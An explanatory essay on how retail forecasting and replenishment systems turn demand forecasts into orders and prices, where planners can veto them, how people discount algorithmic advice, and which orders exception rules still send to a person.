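# The human veto when forecasting systems act on their own in inventory, pricing and planning

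## How a forecast becomes an order or a price, and where a person can stop it

Retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers use planning software to decide how much stock to order, what price to charge and what to produce. The software estimates future demand for each product, mostly from past sales, and turns the estimate into a quantity or a price. Traditionally, a planner or buyer reviewed the result and accepted, changed or rejected it. Many systems can now place the order or change the price without that review, and a person gets involved only when a rule requires it or someone happens to look.

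An override is a person's change to, or rejection of, a forecast, order quantity or price that the system produced. The veto is the power to override, whether or not anyone uses it. If a planner accepts every order for a year, we can't tell from that record alone whether they still had a working veto and found nothing worth refusing, or had lost it without noticing. It therefore helps to follow a single product through the system and see where a person could have acted.

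### From sales records to a sent order

To a supermarket chain, a carton of orange juice is a stock-keeping unit (SKU), meaning one distinct product in its range, and the system plans it separately for each store. The system uses past sales, the stock on hand and on its way, the supplier's lead time (the days between order and delivery) and any details the company has entered about coming promotions. Indira Uppuluri, Walmart's head of supply chain technology, told Supply Chain Dive that the company's own forecasting network uses past demand, planned events and current local and global trends.

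The result is a demand forecast of, say, 20 cartons a day. To turn the forecast into an order, the system needs a policy on how much stock the store should hold. Oracle's *Replenishment*, a chapter of the user guide to release 19.2 of its retail software, lists ten such policies. Under some, the system doesn't use the forecast and refills the shelf to a fixed maximum whenever stock drops below a fixed minimum. Under Oracle's "time supply" method, the system calculates the minimum and maximum from forecast sales and a chosen number of days. If the retailer wants between three and seven days of juice in the store, the minimum, or order point, is 60 cartons and the maximum, or target, is 140. With 50 cartons in stock, the store needs 90. The supplier ships cases of 12, so the system rounds up to 96. This is the order proposal, the quantity that a replenishment system calculates for one product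 at one location before it becomes an order.

Subtracting stock on hand from the target magnifies forecast errors. Suppose the true rate of sale is 20 but the model forecasts 40. The target doubles to 280, the stock on hand stays at 50, and the calculated need rises from 90 cartons to 230, more than two and a half times what the store requires. A forecast error that seems tolerable can therefore produce an order too large for the store's back room.

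Pricing follows the same steps as ordering up to the forecast. The model then estimates sales at several possible prices, and a program called an optimiser picks the one that best meets a stated goal, such as profit or clearing the stock before the season ends. The online fashion retailer Zalando sets discounts in roughly this way. Fixed limits called guardrails, such as a maximum weekly price change, restrict the choice. An online shop can reverse a bad price the next morning, which is easier than undoing a bad purchase order once the goods have been delivered.

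The last step is to send the decision. AWS's *Business workflow*, a guide to an older replenishment product from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the whole process. The system generates a plan on a schedule, including purchase order requests. It approves some requests automatically and flags others for a person, according to criteria in the settings. At a set time, it exports the approved requests to a storage location, where the customer's purchasing system can collect and execute them.

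### Where a person can step in

A person can first intervene at the inputs. When a product lacks a lead time or a stock figure, the AWS system raises an exception so that a planner can supply the missing data before the next cycle. The check doesn't catch a lead time that is present but wrong, and such errors can do a lot of damage. *Supply Chain Planning 2026*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report by Garro, Caffrey and colleagues (2026), describes a medical technology company whose planning system overstated production needs even when the demand figures were accurate, because its lead times, capacity limits and treatment of existing stock did not match actual operations. Planners overrode the output by hand. After the company corrected the parameters and tightened its forecast checks, the demand signal fell by about $100 million within months, and service did not suffer.

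A person can also change the forecast. The usual justification is that the person has relevant information the model lacks, such as a promotion that nobody has entered or a road closure outside the shop. But KPMG's *The new supply chain mandate* (2026) says planners frequently replace the data with intuition and adjust model forecasts to protect particular product categories. Both kinds of change occur, and they look the same in the system.

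A person can also intervene at the final decision. In the AWS product, a planner can change a request's quantity, order date or expected delivery date. SAP's *Replenishment Workbench* describes a screen for the same purpose, where staff check and correct proposals before transferring them to the purchasing system. This is what most people mean by a human veto. It is also the most laborious form, because each correction fixes only one order. If the error comes from an earlier step, it returns in the next run.

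Finally, a person can change rules such as the days of supply, the guardrails and the conditions for automatic approval. Under Oracle's simpler methods, a planner can enter a percentage that raises or lowers the stock target before a temporary change in demand. One such entry can replace dozens of overrides, but it can also do as much harm as dozens of bad ones if the planner forgets to remove it afterward.

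### Advisory and automatic mode

In advisory mode, the system's proposal takes effect only if a person accepts it, while in automatic mode its decision takes effect unless a person stops it. The screens may look the same in both modes, but the difference matters when the planner is unavailable. In advisory mode, the shelf may run empty because nobody approved the order, whereas in automatic mode even a very odd order goes out.

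Real installations mix the two. Oracle's software has an "order control" setting that determines whether the replenishment run creates orders and in what status. Its four values are Manual, Buyer Worksheet, Semi Automatic and Automatic. The retailer chooses a value for each item at each location, so the same buyer may approve every wine order while milk orders go out without review.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What happens if nobody acts |
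|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Every proposal | No order goes out; the old price stays |
| Approval of exceptions only | The proposals that a rule holds back | Held proposals wait; all others take effect |
| Setting rules without seeing decisions | Settings and, at most, summary results | Everything within the rules takes effect |

The middle arrangement depends on exception rules, which determine which automatic decisions the system holds back or shows to a person. SAP's *Release Profile*, part of the documentation for an older forecasting and replenishment product, gives an example. A company using the product sets upper or lower limits on the value or quantity of an order proposal. Proposals within the limits go out automatically, and the rest wait for manual release. The company can also require manual release for whole groups, such as new products or products that are hard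 to forecast. The limits test only the size of an order, so an order for 96 cartons that the shop doesn't need will pass if it falls within them.

Some rules stop orders for reasons other than a bad forecast. Oracle's *Approve Replenishment Orders (rplapprv)* describes a nightly program that compares new orders with the supplier's minimum. If an order falls short, a setting for that supplier determines whether the program keeps it as an unapproved worksheet or deletes it, leaving no order for anyone to review.

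When people set the rules but don't see the decisions, a system is as far from advisory mode as it can be while people still influence the outcome. Garro and colleagues describe a consumer products company that has moved partway toward this. Its software adjusts forecasts in response to weather, social media trends and competitors' prices, within limits the company set beforehand, and planners spend their time on the exceptions.

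### When a veto is meaningful

Nearly all of these arrangements leave a person with some formal right to intervene, so that right is a poor guide to whether the veto is meaningful. A meaningful veto must meet four conditions: the decision reaches a person in time, the person can tell bad decisions from good ones, no penalty deters the person from refusing, and refusal changes what the company does.

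As a system makes more decisions, the first thing people lack is time to review them. Pattnaik, a former engineering director at Walmart, reports in *How Walmart Uses Apache Kafka for Real-Time Replenishment at Scale* that the company's system processed close to 100 million SKUs in under three hours a day. Walmart would need more than nine thousand people working without a break to look at each SKU for one second in that window. At that volume, people can't review every decision and can veto only those that an exception rule selects.

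To tell a bad decision from a good one, a reviewer needs more than a number like "96". They need either information the system lacks or a view of how it arrived at that number. The consumer products company in the BCG report uses software that shows how much of a forecast comes from weather, promotions or competitors' moves, which at least gives a planner something to disagree with. If the forecast counts on a promotion that the planner knows the company has cancelled, the planner can see the error.

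Penalties for refusing an order are often informal. A firm may ask buyers for a written reason when they override the system but not when they accept its order. Buyers may also be blamed if they cut an order and the shelf runs empty, while no one in particular may be held responsible for a surplus that the system ordered. Such penalties give buyers a reason to accept orders they doubt.

A planner's refusal must change what the company executes, but software can undo it. In the AWS product, a planner who corrects a request can mark it as "Firmed", and the system keeps the correction if the planner reruns the plan manually. The next scheduled run, however, clears firmed requests and generates new ones from current data, so the planner has to make the correction again unless the corrected request has already gone to purchasing. Staff can also disregard the plan later in the process. According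 to KPMG's paper, warehouse and logistics teams often ignore plans that rest on assumptions they cannot carry out. In such a firm, a planner may override the software and still not affect what arrives at the store.

A planner who meets all four conditions can change the outcome, but the changes may not raise profit. The planner can lose the company money by refusing good orders, and a company might earn more after removing a working veto. To learn whether vetoes raise profit, someone has to compare results with and without them.

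### How far firms had gone by 2026

The surveys of 2025 and 2026 give a rough picture, and their headline numbers appear to contradict one another. They measure attitudes, plans and perceived benefits, not how many orders went out without approval.

RELEX Solutions sells planning and replenishment software to retailers, so it has a commercial interest in the results of its January 2026 survey of 514 leaders in retail, manufacturing, wholesale and supply chains. According to The Shelby Report, 54 percent preferred AI to make recommendations and people to make the final decisions, while 10 percent would trust AI to make supply chain decisions fully independently. Confidence in AI had risen over the previous year for 67 percent. Briggs (2026) reports that in the United Kingdom, Germany and France, 53 percent wanted people to decide and 15 percent would trust independent decisions.

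RELEX Solutions' *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) describes the 10 percent in one place as the share who trust AI with critical decisions without human review, and in another as the share comfortable with AI making "some decisions solo", which takes much less trust. The article calls the present division of labour "the middle step, not the destination", a view in which RELEX has a commercial interest because it sells more autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that many people think only of generative AI when they hear the term "AI", so a manager who would never trust "AI" with an independent decision may well run a replenishment system that has released routine orders by itself for years.

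By contrast, KPMG's *The State of Next-Gen Supply Chain* (2026) found that 78 percent of its 462 respondents, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, planned to reach at least a moderate level of autonomy by 2027. Of all respondents, 31 percent expected to be moderately autonomous, 28 percent largely so and 19 percent almost fully. These are intentions, and a "moderately autonomous" firm could still have people approving every large order, so the result does not strictly conflict with RELEX's. Respondents may also have overrated their companies, since 84 percent said theirs had completely digitalised its supply chain operations, up from 20 percent in 2024.

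The research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 469 chief executives and senior business leaders between March and November 2025, and eight in ten expected autonomous business to become the dominant form by 2030. Supply chain leaders, who would have to build it, sounded more cautious. Of the 140 Gartner (2026) surveyed in November 2025, only 17 percent were pursuing an immediate redesign of their processes around AI, while the other 83 percent were adding it case by case or scaling it up gradually. After two Gartner conferences in the spring of 2026, McDaniel (2026) reported in *The Messy Reality of Supply Chain Automation* that machine learning had long since automated forecasting but that most companies had no autonomous process acting on the forecast. It was unclear how much work firms had automated, but "very little" was truly autonomous. Gartner advised limiting full automation to low-risk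 decisions for the time being, according to *AI to Resolve 60% of Supply Chain Disruptions by 2031* in Food Logistics.

BCG's survey of more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025 fits this more modest reading. Garro and colleagues call fully autonomous planning an aspiration. About one in five respondents said that planning automation or AI had delivered meaningful value, and 7 percent said so of generative AI and AI agents, compared with 74 percent for dashboards and reports. BearingPoint, another consultancy, surveyed 620 executives and reports in *Autonomous intelligent supply chains* that 8 percent of their companies had fully integrated AI-driven planning. The surveys suggest that by 2026 automatic forecasting was common and automatic action much less so. Routine replenishment under fixed rules is a large exception, which the survey questions may hardly have covered.

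Averages also don't show what the biggest operators do. Amazon had automated much of its retail buying years before these surveys. Walmart (2025) says that a system called Self-Healing Inventory detects surplus stock and automatically reroutes it to the stores that need it most, which has saved more than $55 million. Uppuluri told Supply Chain Dive that Walmart's systems can correct inventory problems "without requiring constant manual intervention", for instance by adjusting replenishment schedules when demand surges. On another of its pages, Walmart says AI agents do work ranging from deciding where inventory sits to coordinating delivery. These statements establish that Walmart moves stock it already owns without waiting for approval, but not whether an order to an outside supplier needs a buyer's consent. Pattnaik, an engineer writing about message handling on a software vendor's blog,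 comes closest to answering that question, describing a planning engine that publishes the day's order plan for other systems to pick up and act on. Pattnaik mentions no approval step, but would have had little reason to mention one in a post on that subject.

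## How planners treat surprising forecasts when they have the last word

In advisory mode, a planner who finds a proposal surprising can accept it or reject it, but people often do neither and settle on something in between. This is discounting, which means moving a surprising output part of the way back toward what the person expected. Suppose a shop has no garden chairs in stock. The planner expects it to sell 100 next week, the system forecasts 300, and the planner orders 200. As a formula:

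order = planner's expectation + *w* × (system's figure − planner's expectation)

Here *w* is the weight the planner gives to the system, in this case one half. At *w* = 0 the planner ignores the system, and at *w* = 1 the system's figure goes through unchanged, as happens in automatic mode when nobody steps in.

Psychologists have measured this weight in experiments where people make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues that put the average weight on the advice at 0.39. At that weight, the planner would order 178 chairs. The figure describes advice in general, so it is only a rough guide to how planners treat their software.

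Planners have good statistical reasons to discount the system's forecast somewhat. If the planner and the system are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will usually be closer to the truth than either one. If one is more accurate, it deserves more weight. Suppose the planner's forecasts typically miss by 60 units and the system's by 30, with unrelated errors and no tendency to miss high or low. The expected squared error is then smallest when the system gets a weight of 60² / (60² + 30²), or 0.8. A planner who gives it 0.39 makes too little use of the system's forecast.

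The calculation assumes that the planner's errors are unrelated to the forecasting model's, but the two will share some mistakes if both start from last year's sales. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who has private information, receives an AI recommendation and may combine the two badly. In their model, the benefit of the AI depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. When a planner's forecast and the system's forecast are based on the same sales data, a planner who treats their agreement as independent confirmation will be too confident in both.

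### What the half-way order costs

Averaging works best when the truth is likely to lie between the two estimates, but sometimes the truth can't lie there. Suppose a popular television programme might feature the garden chair, and the shop will sell 300 if it does and 100 if it doesn't. The planner's order of 200 is then certain to be wrong by 100 units, while an order for 300 is either exactly right or wrong by 200.

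The better order depends on *p*, the probability that the system is right, and on how the company counts errors. Under squared loss, where an error twice as large counts four times as much, the half-way order always has a loss of 100², or 10,000. Full execution has no loss when the system is right and a loss of 200², or 40,000, when it is wrong, so its expected loss is 40,000 × (1 − *p*). That is below 10,000 when *p* is above 75 percent. Under absolute loss, where every unit of error counts the same, the half-way order always has a loss of 100, and full execution has an expected loss of 200 × (1 − *p*), which is lower when *p* is above 50 percent.

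Under absolute loss, a compromise is never the single best choice. The planner should order 300 if they think the system is more than 50 percent likely to be right, and 100 if they think it is less likely than that. At exactly 50 percent, every order from 100 to 300 does equally well. Under squared loss, however, the best order is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so a planner who thinks the system has a 70 percent chance of being right should order 240.

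Real costs follow neither rule exactly. If a missed sale costs the shop four times as much as a leftover chair, ordering 300 is better than ordering 200 whenever the system has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. But if 200 surplus chairs would fill the back room and block other deliveries, large errors do disproportionate damage and squared loss is the better approximation. Discounting can therefore be reasonable, but it is a mistake to give the same weight to a forecast that is almost certainly right and one that is almost certainly wrong.

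### Distrust of software

People may discount software for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. According to the forecasting textbook chapter *Human judgment*, they found that people tend to forgive an expert's forecasting error but quickly lose trust in an algorithm that makes a similar one. Demand is noisy, so even an excellent model will be visibly wrong every week. A planner who remembers each miss will trust the model less over time, although the model has not changed.

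The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal Management Science, cites a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues for the finding that people resist an algorithm less if they have some control, such as the right to modify its forecasts. The right to override can therefore help a company in two ways. It lets planners add knowledge that the model lacks, and it makes them willing to use the model at all. A company in advisory mode may reasonably accept some pointless adjustments to get the second benefit, whereas in automatic mode the order goes out whether or not the planner likes the model.

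Researchers disagree about how general algorithm aversion is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They cite experiments from the late 1990s in which participants agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a person, even after they had seen the system err. But *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of ordering at a European supermarket chain, cites Logg and colleagues in reporting that practitioners seem more reluctant than students to follow algorithms. Experiments with more trusting volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to how planners behave.

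The special issue's introduction describes a field study by Liu and colleagues of drivers on a ride-sharing platform that recommended where to go for the next passenger. Drivers were less likely to follow a surprising recommendation, one that conflicted with their own experience of that place at that hour or with what other drivers were doing. This is reasonable if the driver's experience includes information the algorithm lacks. But if the algorithm already has the records of thousands of drivers, it mostly means that people ignore the advice when they could learn something new from it.

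Discounting can affect when an order is placed as well as its size. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), an abstract on a field experiment with store managers, reports that they constantly postponed recommended orders and rushed to order when the system recommended none. A manager who waits three days and then orders the full quantity looks compliant in the quantity data, but the shelf may have been empty in the meantime.

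### The same weight whether or not the planner knows something

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) found that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and keep the weight roughly constant, whether or not they have valuable private information (relevant information that the model lacks). The researchers call this naive advice weighting. Distrust alone would instead lead people to give the algorithm too little weight everywhere.

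Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 chairs and 100 tables, and the system forecasts 300 of each. The planner knows that the company has cancelled a chair promotion that the forecast still includes. The planner has no such information about the tables, but 300 seems high. If the system is usually accurate, it makes sense to order about 100 chairs and close to 300 tables. A planner who always averages the two numbers orders 200 of each, relying too much on the system for the chairs and too little for the tables.

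Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. The result explains how people with useful knowledge can still make a good forecast worse. Their knowledge helps on a few products, but the averaging adds error on all the others.

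In a second experiment, participants were told which inputs the algorithm uses but not how it uses them, a remedy called feature transparency. They became better at judging when to depart from the algorithm, and their prediction error fell by 25 percent. The remedy is easy to apply because it works even when the model is a black box. A planner who learns that the model includes the promotion calendar but not roadworks can stop correcting for promotions and concentrate on the closed road outside the shop.

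In a third experiment, the researchers tried to move people away from averaging. They encouraged participants to start from the algorithm's prediction and depart from it only because of their private information, and prediction error fell by 34 percent. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect such a benefit. A company can ask a person how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it does not use, instead of asking for a complete forecast. The paper proves, in simplified mathematical models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's answers contain random error. Our planner would answer "minus 200" for the chairs and "zero" for the tables, and both orders would be correct.

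In a company, though, planners must first decide whether what they know is worth anything. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal, in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, ran two experiments on this problem. They gave forecasters a baseline forecast and the average sales increase from past promotions, along with other facts and comments whose predictive value was nil or unknown. The extra material distracted the forecasters from the average. One such distraction is the latest promotion. Suppose promotions have raised sales by 50 percent on average and the latest raised them by 80 percent. If single promotions vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the uncertainty about the average itself is 5 points, the standard Bayesian formula gives a new estimate of

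(20² × 50 + 5² × 80) / (20² + 5²) ≈ 52 percent.

One good promotion should hardly change the forecast, but a planner who remembers it vividly may still enter a figure near 80 percent and record "knowledge of the last campaign" as the reason.

### What companies' adjustment records show

The best-known field evidence comes from an older study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), in which Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 forecasts with outcomes at four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and went in the wrong direction more often, which the researchers attributed to optimism.

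*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), an earlier article on the same companies, describes a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Outside the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. More than a third of the upward adjustments in those three companies were in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and actual sales are 580. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points.

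Fildes and Goodwin attribute the effect of size to social pressure. Senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have a good reason, such as reliable news of a coming event. Small changes don't carry this risk. Some seemed meant mainly to show that the forecaster was still doing the job, and others were hedges against uncertain news. This fits the experiments on naive advice weighting rather well. The valuable overrides are the large ones based on a specific fact, and planners make the rest mostly out of a habit of adjusting the forecast.

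The retailer's forecasters raised the average percentage error from 32 to 65 percent when they adjusted forecasts upward. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often choosing a stock level that demand would seldom exceed, and calling it a forecast, rather than estimating likely sales. The company had never defined what the number meant, so an analyst with only the database would have wrongly concluded that the forecasters were incompetent.

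Other adjustments have more to do with office politics than with demand. The chapter on human judgement lists several political motives, drawing on earlier work by Mello. Salespeople may lower a forecast because it sets their targets and they want to beat them, or raise it so that the factory makes more stock available. KPMG's planners who adjusted forecasts to protect particular product categories seem to belong here too. Explaining the model's inputs to people with these motives won't change much, since they already know the forecast is reasonable.

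The British data are about two decades old, and the software has changed since. Planners then often had to add the effect of a promotion by hand because the statistical forecast left it out. According to the textbook chapter, good models can now account for a promotion's discount, length and advertising. If a company uses such a model, some of the knowledge that made large adjustments valuable is already in the forecast, and a planner who adds it again will count the promotion twice.

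*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), which pooled around 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies, suggests that the basic pattern has nevertheless lasted. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of SKUs. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes, particularly large ones, typically helped. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and they appeared to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative.

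### Informed and uninformed overrides

If a company could tell which overrides reflect real knowledge, it could keep those and refuse the rest. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to divide them, based on a study of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba's warehouses. An algorithm there tells packing workers which items to put in which box and in what order, and workers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. In an "information deviation", the worker knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution, such as squashing a soft jacket into a smaller box. In a "complexity deviation", the worker finds the instructions too hard to follow and, for instance, uses a larger box.

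Overall, workers' departures from the algorithm's box choices made packing slower. Sun and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to allow for the departures they expected, then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. They report that, for the packages they targeted, the share that workers moved to larger boxes fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. Workers could still choose a different box, but the new instructions gave them less reason to.

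In packing, everyone can see at once whether the goods fit. But when a planner cuts an order for ready meals, no one can tell from the order that day whether the planner knew about a school holiday or misread the sales figures. The supermarket study found a way to tell these cases apart by looking at the days after a product runs out.

### Cutting the order after the shelf runs empty

Suppose customers want 30 ready meals a day, but the shop has only 20 and sells out at two in the afternoon. A good system estimates the lost sales from how fast the meals sold before they ran out, and bases its next proposal on demand of about 30 a day. The planner sees recorded sales of 20 and a proposal that looks too large, and cuts it. Psychologists call this censorship bias, because the stockout has hidden, or censored, part of the demand and the planner mistakes recorded sales for total demand.

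Laboratory experiments had shown the bias among students, but professionals might not have shared it. The supermarket researchers examined 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and chilled ready meals, covering 472 SKUs in three stores of an upmarket chain. The chain had used automatic order proposals for more than three years. In each store, one person per product group saw every proposal and confirmed or changed it. These people earned a fixed salary plus a bonus tied to the store's annual profit, so they had no obvious reason to understock.

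Planners cut the system's proposal in 15 percent of cases (1,370 of 9,361) when the product had not run out in the previous seven days, and in 21 percent (410 of 1,982) when it had. This is the opposite of what common sense suggests, since running out is a reason to order more.

Part of the gap comes from anchoring, the tendency to judge a proposal against the size of recent orders, because the system may propose more than usual after a stockout. Anchoring was the stronger cause of cuts, but after the researchers controlled for the relative size of the proposal and many other factors, including price and hot weather, a recent stockout still raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points. That is about a fifth of the base rate of 8.6 percent, which is lower than the figures above because it also counts days when the system proposed no order. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent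 confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.7 points.

The cuts that followed stockouts did more harm, however. In the researchers' model, the predicted probability that the product would run out again before the next possible delivery was 37 percent after such a cut, against 15 percent after a cut with no recent stockout. Some of that difference is not due to the person, because a product that has just run out is more likely to run out again even if nobody changes the order. After the model accounted for this, the combination of a recent stockout and a cut still carried an extra risk. The findings rest on the habits of about six people, one for each of two product groups in three stores.

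The researchers then asked what would have happened if the software had refused certain cuts. A year later, they collected data from two other stores of the chain on 842 cuts, of which 154 ended in a stockout. They tried three rules on these records and compared the estimated profit from extra sales with the cost of holding and wasting more stock.

| Cuts that the rule blocks | Cuts blocked | Blocked cuts that had ended in a stockout | Change in estimated profit | Change in holding cost |
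|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average (eight units) | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made within seven days of a stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

The two percentages have different bases. Given that a unit's profit averaged 4.14 times its holding cost, blocking small cuts would have lost money and blocking large ones would have gained a little. Blocking only the cuts made soon after a stockout would have brought in slightly more than four times what it cost. It would have blocked 15 percent of cuts and prevented a third of the stockouts that followed a cut.

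The simulation also supports many of the planners' cuts. In 688 of the 842 cuts, the planner saved some stock without causing a stockout. The same was true of 77 of the 128 suspicious cuts. Blocking suspicious cuts is profitable because a lost sale costs much more than a leftover meal, but it would still overrule planners who may have been right. The researchers suggest an on-screen warning as a milder alternative. They also acknowledge that the benefit of blocking would be smaller than estimated if customers buy a similar product when their first choice is missing.

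### What goes when discounting goes

When a company switches from advisory to automatic mode, *w* becomes 1 for every decision that nobody stops. The company usually thinks of this as saving the planners' time. The switch also lets the software's errors take full effect, when planners may have been halving them for years without recognising them as errors.

Suppose the system produces 100 surprises like the garden chairs, in which the planner expects to sell 100 units and the system forecasts 300. The system is right in 60 cases and the planner in the other 40. A planner who always orders 200, halfway between the two, is wrong by 100 units every time, or 10,000 units in total. Automatic execution is wrong by 200 units in 40 cases, or 8,000 in total. Its total error is smaller, but 40 of its orders are 200 units too large, while the planner never misses by more than 100. Automatic execution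 therefore does worse under squared loss, with a total of 1.6 million compared with the planner's 1 million.

When the system acts on its own, the company loses a crude limit on how much damage one bad forecast can do. That limit worked even when the planner had no idea what was wrong. If a data error turns a forecast of 100 into 1,000, a planner who expected about 100 and averages the two numbers orders 550, which is still too many but better than 1,000. A more curious planner calls someone to check the forecast. An automatic guardrail can replace some of this protection, but it will also hold back large forecasts that are correct.

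In return, the company avoids the steady losses from doubting good forecasts. The full order of tables arrives, planners stop making small tweaks and hopeful upward revisions, and the order after a stockout accounts for customers who left without buying. Judging by company records, these uninformed changes are common enough that ending them probably does more good than harm for ordinary products with a reliable model. The case is weaker for rare, large surprises, where planners' adjustments have the best record and mistakes are most expensive.

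Automatic ordering also leaves out the planner's real knowledge, unless the company provides another way to enter it. When planners had the last word, the planner who knew the chair promotion had been cancelled would at least have cut the order to 200. In automatic mode, the shop gets 300 chairs unless someone removes the promotion from the system before the forecast runs.

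## Which automatic decisions still reach a person

The planner who knows that the company has cancelled the chair promotion can prevent the delivery of 300 chairs by removing the promotion before the forecast runs or by stopping the order before it leaves the company. In advisory mode, the planner could also have prevented the delivery by doing nothing, because no order went out without a person's approval.

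### When doing nothing sends the order

The store managers who kept postponing recommended orders were in effect vetoing them by leaving them on the screen. In automatic mode those orders would have gone out, so a planner who doubts an order has to act before it is sent. A planner who felt vaguely uneasy about the chairs could once simply put the order off, but now has to decide what to change and correct it the same day.

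Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, a guide to its Dynamics 365 supply chain software, shows how a company can switch from manual to automatic ordering. A planning run produces planned orders, which have no effect until they are "firmed", meaning turned into actual purchase, transfer or production orders. Planners can select and firm orders by hand. Alternatively, the company can set a number of days, called a firming time fence, and each planning run will firm every planned order whose order date falls within that period.

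The time fence also sets the review window, the time a planner has to object. With a fence of seven days, a planner has about three days to review an order planned ten days ahead before the system firms it. But if a jump in the forecast creates an order for tomorrow, the system firms it in the same run. Planners may therefore have days to review a routine order but no time to review a sudden one.

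Companies can also firm orders with a filter that runs on a schedule. Microsoft warns that careless use can create "massive numbers of unwanted purchase, transfer, and production orders" and tells users to preview the results first. But a preview shows only the orders that match that day, and a nightly job will keep firming whatever matches the filter months later.

A company can restore the old default for some orders by holding them. Oracle's *IPOCS-Lifecycle Allocation and Replenishment Exceptions & Alerts*, which covers a newer product than the Oracle guides above, describes a system that calculates orders first and then alerts. If an order triggers an alert that the company has classified as critical, the system leaves the order for a person to approve. Other alerts appear on the planner's screen without blocking the order, so it can still go through if nobody reviews it, while a held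 order stays unapproved.

### What the exception rules miss

Many exception rules compare a decision with the recent past. *Flowr* (2026), a paper on AI agents for supermarket chains, describes an ordering agent that flags a product for human review when demand is more than 40 percent above its four-week average. This rule would catch the chairs, along with every jump in demand caused by a real heatwave, but it would miss an order that should have changed and didn't. If the shop across the road closes and demand for orange juice doubles, the usual order for 96 cartons will look normal even though it is far too small.

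Rules of this kind also depend on how much variation they treat as normal. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) tested a standard rule on Ukrainian public food purchases, with errors planted in the price records. The rule flags any price more than three standard deviations from the average for its class of goods. It found 92 percent of the errors in which a price was wrong by a factor of 1,000, as when someone confuses grams with kilograms, but only 18 percent of the errors by a factor of five or ten, and 1 percent of milder ones, such as a doubled or halved price. It missed so many because broad classes mix cheap and expensive goods, and because huge errors inflate the standard deviation. A more careful screen, which used narrower groups and set the extremes aside before measuring the spread, found 49 percent of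 the mild errors, but it flagged 5.4 percent of all items instead of 1.7 percent. The test compared purchases by different public bodies, not a retailer's orders with its own history, so the percentages won't carry over to retail. The same rule would probably still miss mild errors there, since a doubled order is well within the normal range for a product whose sales vary widely.

Limits on order value send the largest orders to a person and let smaller ones through without review. According to Gartner's *Preparing Supply Chain Planners for the AI-Enabled Future* (2026), 84 percent of chief supply chain officers expect autonomous agents to make decisions that affect less than 10 percent of the cost of goods sold. A company could stay within that share even if nobody reviewed most of its orders, as long as those orders were small. Order value is also a poor measure of harm, because a factory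 that lacks a two-dollar part may have to stop production.

Rules based on forecast uncertainty flag products whose demand is hard for the model to predict. The agent in *Flowr* does so when its forecast confidence falls below 0.70. But a model's confidence usually reflects its past accuracy, so a false input may not lower it. A forecast that includes a cancelled promotion can have a narrow error range around the wrong number. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) describes a grocery chain whose models kept producing forecasts with unchanged confidence in early 2020, while actual demand for toilet paper differed from the forecasts by orders of magnitude.

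Some rules select orders for review by the product's situation, regardless of the numbers. Oracle's list includes products with a coming promotion, new products and products on a watch list that planners fill in themselves. These rules make better use of a human reviewer than the statistical ones, since a planner is likely to know things about promotions and launches that the system doesn't. The chairs would reach the planner this way, because the cancelled promotion is still in the system. But the rules also send planners many orders that are fine. One of Oracle's alerts flags a product at every store if a single store is short of it, so that a planner can move stock between stores before approving anything. In a chain of 500 stores, a shortage at one store could produce 500 alerts.

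None of these tests works well when the stock record is wrong. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which some orders never arrived, but the ordering algorithm still counted them as on their way and so recommended ordering too little. People who noticed could write off the lost orders and buy more. In the juice example, if 90 cartons are lost in transit but remain in the records, the system calculates that the store has all it needs and orders nothing, so the tests have no large order or departure from a forecast to flag. "Phantom inventory", stock that exists in the records but not in the store, has the same effect.

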